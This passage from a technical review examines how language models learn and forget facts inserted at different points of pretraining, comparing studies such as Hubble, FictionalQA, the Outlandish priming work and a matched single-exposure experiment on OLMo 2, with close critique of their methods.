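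Their measure also combines learning with later losses, because it is taken at the end of the run, whereas effectivity is measured over the 50 steps after an exposure. For passages that appeared once, the last checkpoint assigned the test sentences a lower probability after the run than before it. Failure to learn would not by itself lower the probability, so the biomedical training must have cancelled any gain and caused a further loss. When Kim and colleagues replaced the abstracts with web text, which is closer to OLMo's original data, the drop between the first and last checkpoints shrank from 6.4 percentage points to 3.4.

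In this study, "forgetting" means a drop in scores on six ordinary benchmarks, not the decay of the probes. The drop grew from 2.4% to 7.3% with later checkpoints, even at the lowest learning rate. New training may therefore damage late checkpoints more easily, even where they learn from it equally well.

### Knowledge entropy

Kim and colleagues explain the decline by how the model uses its feed-forward layers. Such a layer adds up thousands of stored vectors, each multiplied by a coefficient that depends on the input. They average the size of each coefficient over many tokens and divide by the total, which gives every vector a share pᵢ. Knowledge entropy is then

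knowledge entropy = sum over layers of (−Σ pᵢ log pᵢ)

Knowledge entropy is highest when a layer uses all its stored vectors equally, and it fell steadily during OLMo's pretraining. The gradient for each vector is proportional to the coefficient the layer gives it, so heavily used vectors also change the most. Kim and colleagues argue that a model late in pretraining keeps overwriting the same vectors, so it learns less and forgets more.

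Across checkpoints, knowledge entropy had a correlation of 0.94 with the improvement on the new facts. This is weak evidence that entropy affects learning, because almost anything that drifts in one direction during pretraining would correlate with that improvement, including the learning rate of the original run. An intervention on the final checkpoint gives better evidence. After the weights behind the least-used half of the vectors were scaled up, the checkpoint learned more and lost less of its earlier ability. It still did worse than a mid-stage checkpoint with similar entropy, and the same treatment hurt the overall performance of earlier checkpoints.

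The change in entropy also seems too small to cut learning by a quarter. In the 1-billion-weight model, the plotted entropy falls by at most about 0.6 from a total of nearly 144. If the fall is spread evenly over 16 layers, it is equivalent to using about 4% fewer vectors.

### Where the three results differ

The experiments differ in almost everything that could affect the answer:

| | Huang and colleagues | Chang and colleagues | Kim and colleagues |
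|---|---|---|---|
| Models | Pythia, 160 million and 2.8 billion weights | OLMo, 1 and 7 billion | OLMo, 1 and 7 billion |
| Earlier training, tokens | 2 to 168 billion | 177 billion to 1.5 trillion | 0.5 to 3.1 trillion (smaller model) |
| Learning rate | Constant: 0.000279 (smaller model), 0.0000746 (larger) | 0.000280 to 0.000101 by checkpoint (larger model), plus constant-rate runs | Peak of 0.0004 in the main runs |
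| Exposures per text | 40 (smaller model) or 20 (larger), same wording | 10 or 1 | 10 paraphrases, or 1 |
| Measure | Longest stretch reproduced | Highest gain within 50 steps | Relative gain by the end of the run |
| Later checkpoints | Memorise more | Gain about the same | Gain less |

Learning rate is the most likely explanation for the difference between the two OLMo studies. Chang and colleagues trained their last checkpoint at almost exactly the rate at which the decline that Kim and colleagues found disappears. Measurement timing probably adds to the difference, since a peak within 50 steps leaves out most of the later damage.

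The Pythia result may differ because even the latest checkpoint Huang and colleagues used had trained on less text than the earliest in either OLMo study. Kim and colleagues suggest that the ability to acquire facts rises until around step 118,000 of OLMo's training and then declines, and that Pythia's whole pretraining ends before the equivalent point. The rise is plausible, but effectivity in OLMo was flat on both sides of the supposed peak, so the later decline may well appear only under large updates.

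The number of repetitions matters mainly because it affects what can be measured. After 20 or 40 exposures, a model can recite part of a passage, and a small advantage at each exposure has accumulated. A comparison of gains from single exposures could easily miss that advantage. None of these studies measured both the early gain in log-likelihood and the length of the reproduced text on the same checkpoints. Doing so would show how much of the disagreement comes from differences in measurement.

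### The plateau before individual facts

Models trained almost entirely on facts help explain why a model learns facts badly very early in training. In *How do language models learn facts?*, Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues (2025) trained a model of 44 million weights from scratch on invented biographies of 64,000 people. Each person had six attributes, such as a birthplace and an employer. The model trained on about 32 biographies per person over 16,000 steps. It was then tested on each person with sentence templates that had never appeared with that person in training.

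Learning went through three phases. The model quickly learned how common each answer was, such as how often a given city occurs as a birthplace. Its error then stayed level for a long time, at the value expected of a model that had learned only these frequencies. It began to link names to attributes only after this plateau. The plateau's length grew almost in proportion to the number of people.

The model was nevertheless developing useful patterns of attention, the mechanism by which a network draws on earlier tokens, during the plateau. These patterns bring information about a name to the point where the model must give the answer. Zucchet and colleagues tested their importance by training a new model from scratch with attention copied from one that had passed the plateau. The new model had no plateau. They think that without the right attention patterns, the error on an answer spreads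 over irrelevant tokens and hardly changes how the network handles the name.

A biography seen during the plateau can thus help build the mechanism the model uses to recall facts, without leaving any lasting knowledge of the person it describes. Zucchet and colleagues conclude that the final model doesn't retain data seen before the plateau ended. A probe that tests only whether the model knows the person would not detect how the biography helped later learning.

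In another experiment they trained on one group of people after another. Later groups became easier to learn, as the Pythia results would suggest, until the falling learning rate slowed everything down. Training on a new group also made the model forget old groups faster than it learned the new one. Near the end of the schedule, the learning rate was so low that in some runs the model finished knowing the second-to-last group better than the last, an exception to the recency effect.

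These abrupt changes of population are harsher than anything in ordinary pretraining, and a large model that trains on varied text may develop its recall mechanisms early. The plateau is therefore a good explanation for poor learning early in a run, but a much weaker one for differences between checkpoints that have already trained on hundreds of billions of tokens.

### Facts that contradict common knowledge

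The content of a text can also affect how long a model retains it. Sun, Miller and colleagues (2024), in *Learning and Unlearning of Fabricated Knowledge in Language Models*, wrote five absurd facts for a dataset called Outlandish. One says that mammals come from Uranus and reached Earth 79 million years ago "riding the space toilet that killed the dinosaurs". Each fact had four or five unusual keywords (for this one, "Uranus", "79", "toilet", "epistemic" and "colonists"). For comparison, each also had an ordinary paragraph that used the same keywords more sensibly, and a version with most of its words scrambled.

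They inserted one fact at a time while fine-tuning PaLM-8B, a Google model with 8 billion weights, and tracked how often its most probable next token was the right keyword. After 200 reworded versions of a fact, the model still predicted keywords correctly 10,000 steps after the last exposure. With as few as 10 exposures, forgetting was fast at first, then levelled off while the model could still predict some keywords. The model forgot the ordinary and scrambled versions much sooner. According to the abstract, facts last "tens of thousands of training steps", but in the reported experiments they tracked them for about 10,000.

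Those 10,000 steps can't be compared directly with steps of pretraining. Most runs had a batch of two examples, so an inserted fact made up half of a batch, whereas a passage in Chang and colleagues' main runs occupied one row in 2,048. The later training used instructions and answers, and little in that data would have changed the model's predictions about mammals and Uranus. The learning rate was constant, however, so a shrinking rate did not protect the facts.

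Sun and colleagues suggest that models remember text best when its novelty falls between the mundane and the random. Five facts are weak evidence for that, and the comparison texts have problems. Two of the supposedly ordinary paragraphs contain odd phrases, "marine multiverse" and "epistemically smaller than Uranus". The paragraphs also differ from the absurd facts in length and opening words. The results are given as keyword accuracy and perplexity rather than retained fractions, so the absurd facts may have lasted longer partly because the model learned them better initially.

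They suggest that an absurd fact may survive so long because later training barely disturbs it. The weight changes from learning the fact were almost at right angles to those from fine-tuning, with a cosine similarity of 0.003, while two successive blocks of exposures to the same fact had a similarity of 0.88. However, unrelated directions in a space of billions of dimensions are nearly always close to right angles. Without the same figure for ordinary and scrambled text, this result also can't explain why those faded faster.

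### Leaks into unrelated answers

The model also used the absurd facts in unrelated contexts. After training on the Uranus fact, it used "79" for the running speed of mammals and the distance they travel. Sun, Aksitov and colleagues (2025) call this effect priming. In *How new data permeates LLM knowledge and how to dilute it*, they studied it with a much larger version of Outlandish, which has 1,320 texts ranging from true statements to random words. Each text contains one of 12 keywords. They tested each text separately, substituting it for one of the eight examples in each of 20 to 40 consecutive batches. The other examples were either instructions or Wikipedia text, and the models were from the PaLM 2, Gemma and Llama families.

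One text associates joy with the colour vermilion. After training on it, a model suggested that polluted water could be vermilion too. The priming score measures such leaks with prompts on the keyword's general theme that have nothing to do with the text:

priming score = average over these prompts of (keyword's probability after training ÷ its probability before)

The keyword's probability in its text before training predicted the score better than the other properties tested, including the text's length and overall loss. Texts that gave the keyword a probability below about one in a thousand caused priming, and the others caused very little. The rarity of the word itself can't explain this, because 110 texts shared each keyword and the pattern held within those groups. The relationship was already visible after three exposures spaced 20 batches apart.

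This creates a measurement problem for surprising probe facts. If "vermilion" has become more likely after any sentence about colour, part of its gain in the test sentence about joy does not reflect knowledge of the fact. Scoring the same ending after unrelated beginnings would show the size of that part. The problem is probably worst for the kind of text that Sun and colleagues earlier found to last longest.

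Sun and colleagues also found two ways to reduce priming while the model still learned the text. The first was to rewrite the text so that it built up to the surprising word in smaller steps. For the 48 texts with the strongest priming, this lowered the median priming score by 75% in PaLM 2 and by about half in Gemma and Llama. Some of that drop could be regression to the mean, since they chose the most extreme cases, but simpler rewrites of the texts reduced priming less. The second was to discard the largest 8% of the weight changes, which cut priming in PaLM 2 by a median of 96%. So priming and learning the text depend at least partly on different weight changes. Sun and colleagues say they do not know the mechanism. Priming rose in step with memorisation in PaLM 2 but not in Gemma or Llama.

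### Documents, lists and the style of invented text

Absurd facts are easy to verify as new, but they are unlike most of what a model trains on. For *FictionalQA*, Kirchenbauer, Mongkolsupawan and colleagues (2025) instead had GPT-4o invent 100 plausible events. For each event, GPT-4o wrote a structured list of people, places and other details, then used it to write news articles, social media posts, encyclopaedia entries, corporate documents and blog posts. It then wrote questions about these documents, and the researchers kept only those it could not answer without the relevant document.

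They then trained finished Llama and Gemma base models on batches with about 5% invented text and 95% ordinary web text. Training on the documents raised accuracy on four-way multiple-choice questions about the events, and larger models scored higher. Training on the lists helped least. The models memorised the lists, with error on them falling almost to zero, but did not get much better at answering the questions.

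This fits Lee and colleagues' finding that textbook chapters and blog posts helped where paraphrases alone did not. But the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of format. There were only 66 training lists, so the model saw each list far more often than each document in the same number of steps, and Kirchenbauer and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't control for this. The questions may also favour the documents, since GPT-4o wrote them from the documents, which can contain details missing from the lists.

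Kirchenbauer and colleagues trained a model on documents covering two-thirds of the events and tested it on questions about all of them. Accuracy rose almost as much for the held-out events as for the events in the training data. A control run on web text alone showed no such improvement, so the invented documents caused it. The model may have learned what kinds of names and details GPT-4o tends to invent, which would help it pick the right option without knowing about the event. The events may also overlap more than intended, as Kirchenbauer and colleagues found many duplicate questions.

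The same effect could account for part of the gains that Chang and colleagues measured. It would matter less for the sharp rise in the few steps after one exposure than for the total gain over ten exposures, because the model's learning of the style accumulates across all the invented passages in the run. A difference-in-differences comparison with held-out events would remove the effect, but in the FictionalQA experiment only a small part of the improvement would then remain as evidence of learned facts.

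## The same insertions at different points of a run: Hubble and whole-batch replacement

Resuming from a saved checkpoint shows how readily a model learns at that stage of pretraining, but not how much of an early text is left in the finished model, because researchers usually stop such runs after a few thousand steps. To measure that, they have to train complete models and vary when the text appears. In *Hubble*, Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025) trained six models with the same passages, biographies and test questions inserted in different parts of the run. In *Train Once, Answer All*, Bordt and Pawelczyk (2025) replaced whole batches at nine points of a single run. Complete runs are expensive, so both projects put many experiments into each one and tested whether the experiments interfered with one another.

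### How Hubble inserts a text

Hubble is a family of open models for studying what happens when training data contains copyrighted text, personal information or the answers to benchmark tests. The inserted texts include passages from books and recent Wikipedia articles, court records, chat logs, invented biographies, and benchmark questions with their answers. Many of these are real texts that could already be in the corpus, so Wei and colleagues first removed any matches from it.

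They built a searchable index of all the training documents. For an inserted text of 11 to 40 tokens, they removed every document that contained it in full. For a longer text of n tokens, they searched for stretches of n/2 tokens, starting a new stretch every n/4 tokens. This finds any document that shares an unbroken three quarters of the text, but misses documents that share less than half or give the same facts in other words. Benchmark questions are often short, and this method would have removed too many documents, so Wei and colleagues instead dropped any question that appeared word for word in the corpus. In total they removed 7,540 documents, less than 0.002% of the corpus.

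Each text is randomly assigned 0, 1, 4, 16, 64 or 256 copies (smaller datasets use fewer levels). For every text with 256 copies, about 28 texts have none, 10 have one, 10 have four, 5 have sixteen and 2 have sixty-four. By these ratios, texts with 256 copies account for about half of the 818,000 insertions. The texts with no copies are a good held-out group because they differ from the others only by chance.

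A training sequence in Hubble is 2,048 tokens long and normally consists of several documents joined end to end. To insert a copy, Wei and colleagues pick a sequence, place the copy between two documents with the usual end-of-document markers around it, and trim the sequence back to 2,048 tokens without cutting the copy. No sequence gets more than one copy. The rest of the data stays in almost exactly the same order as in the control run. In the 100-billion-token corpus, the inserted copies make up 0.08% of the tokens, and a batch of 1,024 sequences contains an average of 17 copies.

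### Six models, six spans

The six timing models have 1 billion weights each and trained on 100 billion tokens over 48,000 steps. Four of them received all the copies within one quarter of the run, and the other two within one half. Wei and colleagues compare them with a regular model, which received the same copies over the whole run, and with a control that received none. The learning rates below are averages calculated from Hubble's schedule, which has a short warm-up and then a cosine fall from 0.0004 to 0.00004:

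| Copies inserted during | Average learning rate | Steps between copies of a 256-copy text | Steps remaining afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| First quarter | 0.00035 | 47 | 36,000 |
| Second quarter | 0.00030 | 47 | 24,000 |
| Third quarter | 0.00016 | 47 | 12,000 |
| Last quarter | 0.00006 | 47 | 0 |
| First half | 0.00033 | 94 | 24,000 |
| Second half | 0.00011 | 94 | 0 |
| Whole run | 0.00022 | 188 | 0 |

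Wei and colleagues tested checkpoints every 2,000 steps and plotted forgetting curves for the four models whose insertions stopped before the end of training. The curves cover only texts inserted 256 times. One measure is the log-likelihood of the Wikipedia passages. The other is how often the model assigns a higher likelihood to the version of a news sentence it trained on than to a paraphrase it didn't train on, where guessing would give 50%. Both measures rose during the insertions, peaked when they ended, and then fell.

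The rise before the fall shows that the early model could learn, so a plateau like the one Zucchet and colleagues found does not explain the weak traces of early text. The curves are too coarse to show more than this general shape. In a quarter-length span, the model trains on about 42 copies of each text between checkpoints, so the curves don't show the jump and partial loss after each copy.

Wei and colleagues found no memorisation at the end of training in the model given the copies in the first quarter. The model given them in the last quarter had memorised more than the regular model. They report these scores only in a plot, so the ranking is clearer than the size of the differences.

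The comparison between the first and last quarters is easier to interpret. Both models received the same texts at the same density, in a shuffled corpus whose content didn't change during the run. The learning rate was about six times higher in the first quarter, which should have helped the early copies, but the late ones still had the stronger effect. Later training must therefore have erased much of what the early copies had taught. The comparison with the regular model mixes two differences, because copies in the last quarter were both more recent and four times closer together.

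### Whether to put sensitive data first

Based on these results, Wei and colleagues recommend that developers place sensitive data early in training. Under Hubble's conditions, this clearly reduces what the finished model can reproduce, and it requires no extra computation. But there are several reasons to doubt that it's good general advice.

One is that the benefit is likely to be largest for text with many copies. Rare text is hard to detect in the first place, as Wei and colleagues' own tests on larger runs show. They measured how well an attacker could tell inserted passages from held-out ones by their loss (the negative of log-likelihood). The score is the chance that an inserted passage has a lower loss than a held-out one, so 0.5 is guessing. These are the results for passages from little-read books, in models trained on 500 billion tokens with copies throughout the run:

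| Copies | 1 billion weights | 8 billion weights | 8 billion weights, control |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.520 | 0.539 | 0.522 |
| 4 | 0.504 | 0.556 | 0.486 |
| 16 | 0.552 | 0.732 | 0.495 |
| 64 | 0.730 | 0.996 | 0.540 |
| 256 | 0.999 | 1.000 | 0.545 |

The control trained on none of these passages, so its scores differ from 0.5 only because the groups of passages happen to differ. For passages with a single copy, the 8-billion-parameter model scores barely higher than the control, so placing them early can do little more to protect them from this attack. Early placement would help most with heavily repeated text, but removing the duplicates is a more direct remedy.

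Early placement also requires the developer to find every copy of the text, since Wei and colleagues showed forgetting only when exposure stops. A developer who can find every copy could delete them all instead. Moving the text is better than deleting it only if the model learns something useful from it and retains that after forgetting the text itself. The timing results measure only memorisation, so they don't show whether this happens.

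The advice also depends on the learning-rate schedule. In OLMo 2, Banaei and colleagues found that the final effect of a single exposure hardly depended on when it occurred during the first 90% of the run. They warn against extending that result to other schedules. The same caution applies to Hubble, because Wei and colleagues trained only one model for each span, all with 1 billion weights, and their 8-billion-weight models memorise text from fewer copies.

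Finally, placing sensitive data early in training protects it only in the finished model. The repository for Allegro Lab's *Hubble* also has intermediate checkpoints to download, and in some of these, memorization of the early insertions is close to its peak. These checkpoints are useful for research, but a developer who released checkpoints of a model trained on real personal data would expose much of the data that early placement was meant to protect.

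Wei and colleagues also recommend diluting sensitive data in a larger corpus. On nearly all their tests, memorisation increased more slowly with the number of copies when they trained on 500 billion tokens instead of 100 billion. In the longer run, a text with 256 copies occurs about once every 930 steps instead of every 188, so more of the gain from each copy fades before the next. This fits the idea that a fact's likelihood plateaus at a level that depends on how often the fact occurs.

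### Replacing whole batches

Hubble studies repeated text, whereas Bordt and Pawelczyk studied ordinary text that the model trained on once. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model from scratch for 100,000 steps, or 210 billion tokens. At each 10% mark from 10% to 90% of training, they replaced one entire batch of about 2.1 million tokens with a batch from a part of the same shuffled corpus that neither their model nor the control reached.

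The control was the developer's own OLMo 2 run, which started with the same weights and trained on the same batches in the same order, apart from the experimental changes. The replacement batch comes from the same distribution as the rest of the data, so training on it avoids teaching the model an unusual style, which was a problem with passages written by GPT-4.

Bordt and Pawelczyk plot the results for the batches at steps 30,001, 50,001 and 70,001. The loss on each batch dropped at once but reached its lowest point only about 25 steps later. They suspect momentum causes the delay. Momentum is also why Chang and colleagues looked for the peak within 50 steps of an exposure.

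After that, the loss rose back to the control's level. Bordt and Pawelczyk took the design from Pagliardini and colleagues, who had used it to compare optimizers. Compared with that earlier work, Bordt and Pawelczyk found smoother curves and a faster return to the control's level. They think OLMo 2's stable training explains the smoothness, and that the speed probably depends on factors such as model size and batch size.

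The learning rate is a less serious problem here than in Hubble. Bordt and Pawelczyk used the almost flat beginning of a much longer cosine schedule until step 90,000, then lowered the rate linearly to zero. The three plotted batches therefore had nearly the same learning rate, and all three were forgotten. But none came from the last 10,000 steps, where the shrinking updates would most protect a recent batch from being forgotten.

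A return to the control's level doesn't prove complete forgetting either. By the end of training, the experimental model was slightly worse at predicting ordinary held-out text, with a loss of 2.6100 against 2.6088 for the control. This difference could cancel out a remaining gain of about 0.001 nats on a replaced batch. Comparing each batch with similar text that neither model had trained on would correct for the difference, as Speck and Shepard's comparison between injected models did for drift.

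The same run contains other evidence of a recency effect. Every 1,000 steps, Bordt and Pawelczyk added random noise to the embeddings (the vectors that represent the input tokens) of some training examples. They later tested whether the model's gradient on each clean example was aligned with the noise it had received. Noise from later in the run was easier to detect. This test can detect examples that appeared only once, whereas comparing losses on ordinary text that appeared once detected no effect.

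### Benchmark questions and a moving target

Bordt and Pawelczyk also inserted questions from seven benchmarks with the correct answers. They spread one set over the whole run, with 4, 12, 36 or 144 copies per question, and held 10,000 questions out of training. The finished model scored about one percentage point higher on questions with 4 copies than on held-out questions, and 19 points higher on questions with 144 copies.

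Another set of questions appeared only between roughly 30 and 60 billion tokens. Most of the advantage on these questions disappeared over the next 150 billion tokens, but at the end it was still statistically significant for questions with 144 copies and for those with the fewest copies, though not for those in between. Bordt and Pawelczyk suspect that the groups differed in difficulty. If so, difficulty could also explain the remaining advantage at 144 copies. Comparing each group's score with the control's score on the same questions would help to settle this.

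If the advantage at 144 copies is real, it is hard to reconcile with Hubble's first-quarter model, in which Wei and colleagues found no memorisation after more copies and only half as much later training. The results may differ because Hubble's test was less precise. Bordt and Pawelczyk had 2,000 questions with 144 copies each, while Hubble's datasets have on average only about 100 texts each with 256 copies. Wei and colleagues justify these small groups by noting that a model's predictions vary little on strongly memorised text. That is true near the peak of memorisation, but not after the model has forgotten most of the text. With 100 texts and an accuracy near 50%, the standard error is 5 percentage points, so the test could easily miss a small remaining effect.

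In a further experiment, Bordt and Pawelczyk adjusted the number of insertions during training to find out how much exposure a fact needs. They took four of Chang and colleagues' fictional passages and had a small GPT model write 10,000 paraphrases of each. Every 1,000 steps, they measured the probability that the model being trained assigned to correct answers about the passages. They inserted more paraphrases when this probability was below a slowly rising target and fewer when it was above.

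Keeping the probability near its target took between 0.1 and 0.8 million tokens of paraphrases per 1,000 steps, or 26 million over the whole run. That is about 6.5 million tokens per passage, or 0.003% of the training data. At the end the model answered 25% of the questions correctly. The token count is useful because it relates to what the model can answer, which Chang and colleagues never tested. But it probably overstates the minimum. The model must have forgotten much of the early material by the end, so a developer who wanted only the finished model to know the facts might have needed far less text, inserted late.

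### The saving from shared runs

The replaced batches, benchmark questions and fictional passages were three of ten experiments in the same run. Others tested mathematical reasoning, hidden triggers that make a model misbehave, and the memorisation of random strings. Together, the ten experiments changed 3.7 billion tokens, or 1.8% of the data. Training took 15 days on eight H100 processors, or 2,880 processor-hours, so ten separate runs would have taken 28,800. For the control, Bordt and Pawelczyk started from the developer's checkpoint at step 90,000, so they had to train only the last tenth of the run.

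Bordt and Pawelczyk repeated the ten experiments in models of 179 million, 546 million and 2.7 billion weights, and the effects generally grew with model size. Five of the experiments reproduced findings that other researchers had obtained in separate runs. This is some evidence that the experiments did not distort each other, but the two researchers were trying to confirm the earlier conclusions, not the exact numbers.

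In Hubble, one 1-billion-weight run on 100 billion tokens takes 1,130 hours on the older A100 processors, so testing all the inserted datasets at once in every timing run saves compute. In both projects, thousands of inserted texts give a precise average for one run. But they all share the same starting weights and data order, so they can't be used to estimate how much the result would vary if the run were repeated with a different seed.

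### Testing for interference

Sharing a run is valid only if the experiments don't affect each other's results. Bordt and Pawelczyk define independence formally. If Yᵢ is the measured outcome of experiment i, the experiments are independent when

distribution of Yᵢ with experiment i alone = distribution of Yᵢ with experiment i and any set of the others

Checking this for every combination of ten experiments would require over a thousand full training runs. Instead, they train an existing checkpoint for 100 steps with about 1% of the data replaced by material from one experiment, then measure the outcomes of all the experiments. Repeating this for each experiment gives a table of how each one's data affects the results of the others. A last run includes the data from all the experiments together.

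To check that the test could detect interference, they applied it to benchmarks, which often contain similar questions. Training on the answers to ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions, raised accuracy on the harder ARC-Challenge by 6.2 percentage points. They found no significant effect of one pretraining experiment on another. The mathematics data, for example, raised accuracy on the easiest mathematics problems by 45.4 points but left the other outcomes roughly unchanged. Tests on a later checkpoint and on models with 7 and 13 billion weights gave similar results.

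This test is best at detecting large and immediate effects. A change counts as significant only if it exceeds the largest swing that Bordt and Pawelczyk saw over 2,000 steps of ordinary training, so the test would miss smaller effects. The test also doesn't work for experiments that remove text from the whole run, because the checkpoint has already trained on that text.

Wei and colleagues used complete training runs to test whether the three groups of inserted text interfere with each other. They trained three more 1-billion-weight models, one with only the copyright texts, one with only the personal information and one with only the benchmark questions. Each matched the regular model on its own kind of text. This test gives stronger evidence about the finished model than a 100-step test, but it used about 3,400 processor-hours and covers only interference between the three groups.

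Some of Hubble's insertions clearly did interfere with others in the same group. The models trained on invented biographies also assigned higher likelihood to held-out biographies, which follow the same template. In WinoGrande, a benchmark of ambiguous sentences, each question has a near-identical twin with the opposite answer. Wei and colleagues inserted only one of each pair, and the models then did worse on the twins than on unrelated held-out questions. In ELLie, a test of sentences with omitted words, many items share the same opening sentence, and random assignment gave some of these different numbers of copies. The models scored above 50% on items that were never inserted, while the control scored near zero. Wei and colleagues concluded that ELLie was unsuitable for studying the effect of the number of copies.

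Held-out texts are therefore a reliable baseline only if they don't overlap too closely with the inserted ones. With WinoGrande twins, inserting one question lowers the baseline measured on the other, so comparing the two would exaggerate how much the model had memorised.

Neither project directly tested whether one experiment changes how fast the model forgets another's data. A 100-step test is too short to show this, and Wei and colleagues compared groups on the regular model, which received copies until the end of training. This kind of interference matters most for forgetting curves, because related text inserted later could refresh the model's memory of an earlier probe or help erase it.

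## One exposure in OLMo 2, compared with an identical run without it

Banaei and colleagues measured how much a finished model retains of an ordinary document that it trained on once. They did this for thousands of documents by repeating an official training stage of OLMo 2 with the documents inserted. They were studying membership inference, which means telling from a model's output whether a given document was in its training data, but they also scored every document on checkpoints from the whole stage. Their data therefore show how the effect of a single exposure changes with further training. Wei and colleagues' forgetting curves cover texts with 256 copies, and Bordt and Pawelczyk replaced two million tokens at a time, so neither design measures the effect of one document seen once.

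### Matched documents and a coin flip

The model has 1 billion weights. Ai2 pretrained it on four trillion tokens and then put it through mid-training, a shorter stage of 50 billion tokens in which the learning rate fell linearly to zero. Banaei and colleagues started from the same checkpoint as Ai2, restored the optimizer's state, and reconstructed the order of the data from the random seed. Their run used the same text as Ai2's at every position except where they inserted a document. Ai2's released run could therefore serve as the control, so they had to train only one new model.

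The two runs match in their data but not in every arithmetic operation. Ai2's run used 256 processors, while the new run used 16 and had different code for the attention and the loss. The resulting small numerical differences would have made the runs drift apart even without any insertions.

Each inserted document replaced text in one or more windows of 4,096 tokens, and any space left at the end kept its original text. In total, 12,414 copies of 7,814 documents replaced 0.135% of the tokens in the stage. Most of the documents were arXiv papers, Wikipedia pages and StackExchange posts.

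The researchers sorted the candidate documents from each source by length, then by how well the starting checkpoint predicted them, and paired neighbours. A coin flip decided which document in each pair went into the training data. To make sure the documents were new to the model, they searched all the pretraining and mid-training data for shared passages of at least 40 words, and replaced 156 candidates. Their main results come from 4,832 pairs in which the included document appeared once.

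### Two subtractions

The estimator compares each document across the two runs, then compares the partners. With L for the log-likelihood per token,

gain of a document = L in the run with insertions − L in the control run

effect of one exposure = average over pairs of (gain of the inserted document − gain of its partner)

This is Lesci and colleagues' difference-in-differences with a second run instead of an earlier checkpoint, so on average it also cancels the drift between the runs.

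At the end of mid-training, the effect was +0.0221 nats per token, with a standard error of 0.0004. Training on a document once had made a typical token in it about 2.2% more probable. The inserted document had the larger gain in 85.4% of pairs. The standard error reflects variation between documents but not between training runs, because there was only one run with insertions.

The differences within pairs had a standard deviation of 0.031, larger than the effect, so the effect is hard to see in any one document. With a threshold that wrongly flags 1% of the held-out documents, the comparison with the control identified only 3.8% of the inserted ones. Averaging over 13 matched pairs is enough for an 80% chance of detecting the effect at the 5% significance level.

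Using an inexact control made little difference to the estimated effect. Ai2 had also released a run of the same stage with the data in a different order, and using it as the control gave the same effect of 0.0221, with slightly more scatter. On text that neither of Ai2's runs had trained on, the two differed by 0.0001 nats per token on average. Speck and Shepard found much more drift between their small models, probably because those models diverged with nearly all their training still ahead, whereas the OLMo 2 runs started from a model already trained on four trillion tokens.

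Much of the effect seems to depend on the form of the text. For 271 pairs of papers, the researchers inserted text derived from the LaTeX source and later scored text extracted from PDFs of the same papers. The effect on the PDF text was 35% of the effect on the LaTeX text, with a wide uncertainty range (10% to 53%).

### Papers that neither model had trained on

The held-out partners also became more likely. Held-out arXiv papers gained 0.0421 nats per token over the control, nearly twice the 0.0232 that a paper gained from its own insertion. Other arXiv papers that the researchers never considered for insertion gained 0.0440. The shift was much smaller for Wikipedia pages (0.0107) and StackExchange posts (0.0066).

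The most likely cause is that the model learned something general from the inserted papers, since arXiv accounted for 90% of the inserted tokens. But the amount of inserted text doesn't explain the order of the other sources, and the differences in hardware and code may account for part of the shift, so Banaei and colleagues don't claim that the shift grows with the amount of related text.

Without the partners, the results would have been badly inflated. An inserted arXiv paper gained about 0.065 nats per token over the control, and only about a third of that came from training on the paper itself. A simulated test compared sets of 13 arXiv papers with StackExchange posts, none of which had been in the training data, and wrongly identified the papers as training data more than 99.9% of the time. Testing more documents doesn't remove this error, because it affects all of them in the same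 direction.

The shift also matters for attribution. The run included about 7,000 copies of arXiv papers. If they contributed equally to the shift, removing one copy would lower the likelihood of another arXiv paper by about 0.000006 nats per token, too little to measure. Yet all the other papers together raised the likelihood of an inserted paper more than its own copy did. As with the invented harbour pages, removing documents one at a time would not reveal their combined effect.

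### An even result that hides forgetting

In the final model, the effect hardly depended on when the copy was inserted. Over the first 90% of the stage, each 1,000-update delay in insertion increased the effect by only 0.00036 nats per token. Someone who had only the final model might conclude that a single exposure survives 45 billion tokens of further training almost intact.

The researchers grouped documents by insertion date and calculated the effect at each of 24 checkpoints. Before the insertion, the effect was within 0.0011 of zero in every group. After the insertion, it jumped and then faded. Both runs trained on the same text from then on, so the effect did not fade because the control trained on something that the other model had missed.

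Early copies had a much higher peak than late ones but lost far more of it. Multiplying the peak by the retained fraction gives nearly the same final effect:

| Copies inserted | Measured peak (nats per token) | Retained at the end | Final effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before update 4,000 | 0.0843 | 21% | 0.0177 |
| After update 20,000 | 0.0217 | 82% | 0.0178 |

Copies inserted between these two groups must have had a final effect of about 0.024, a third more than the copies at either end, because the average over all the copies was 0.0221 and the insertions were spread evenly over the stage. Insertion date still matters far less for the final effect than for the peaks, which differ by a factor of four.

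With all the dates pooled, the retained fraction of the gain was 68% at 1,000 to 2,000 updates after the copy, 39% at 4,000 to 6,000, and 19% at 12,000 to 16,000. These figures are upper limits because the checkpoints were 1,000 updates apart, so the first measurement came on average 495 updates after the copy, when some of the gain had already been lost.

The straight line fitted to Chang and colleagues' data, on which 44% of a gain remains after 495 steps, gives a rough estimate of how much had been lost. If gains faded at the same rate here, early copies kept only about 9% of their real peak. The pooled figures then imply a loss of 20% to 24% of the real peak for each tenfold increase in elapsed updates, close to the decay constants of 0.20 to 0.26 that Chang and colleagues found for exact sentences after ten identical copies. The agreement may be partly luck, because the models and learning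 rates were different and because only copies from the first half of the stage could have 12,000 updates after them.

### How a falling learning rate produces the match

The learning rate affects a copy twice. A higher rate at the moment of exposure makes the model learn more from the copy, and higher rates afterwards make later updates erase more of it. In this stage, the rate was

learning rate at update t = 0.0000745 × (1 − t / 23,842)

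The amount of later disturbance depends on both the number of remaining updates and their size. Adding up the learning rates of all the later updates combines the two. Because the rate falls in a straight line to zero, the sum is the area of a triangle:

summed learning rate after update t = ½ × learning rate at t × updates left

The number of updates left is proportional to the learning rate at t, so the sum of the learning rates after t is proportional to the square of that rate. A copy at update 2,000 gets about 12 times the learning rate of a copy at update 22,000, but the learning rates after it add up to about 140 times as much.

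Suppose the gain at exposure is proportional to the learning rate, and the fraction retained depends only on the summed learning rate afterwards. The final effect is the gain multiplied by the retained fraction. This product is the same for every exposure date if the retained fraction falls as one over the square root of the sum, because that square root is proportional to the learning rate at exposure and cancels it. If forgetting is faster than this, late copies end up stronger, and if it is slower, early copies do.

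Forgetting may not follow a square root, and it can't do so at the very end of the run, where the formula would give a retained fraction above 100%. A copy inserted in the last few updates must have almost no final effect, because the learning rate is almost zero. This would explain why the final effect was largest for copies inserted in the middle of the stage.

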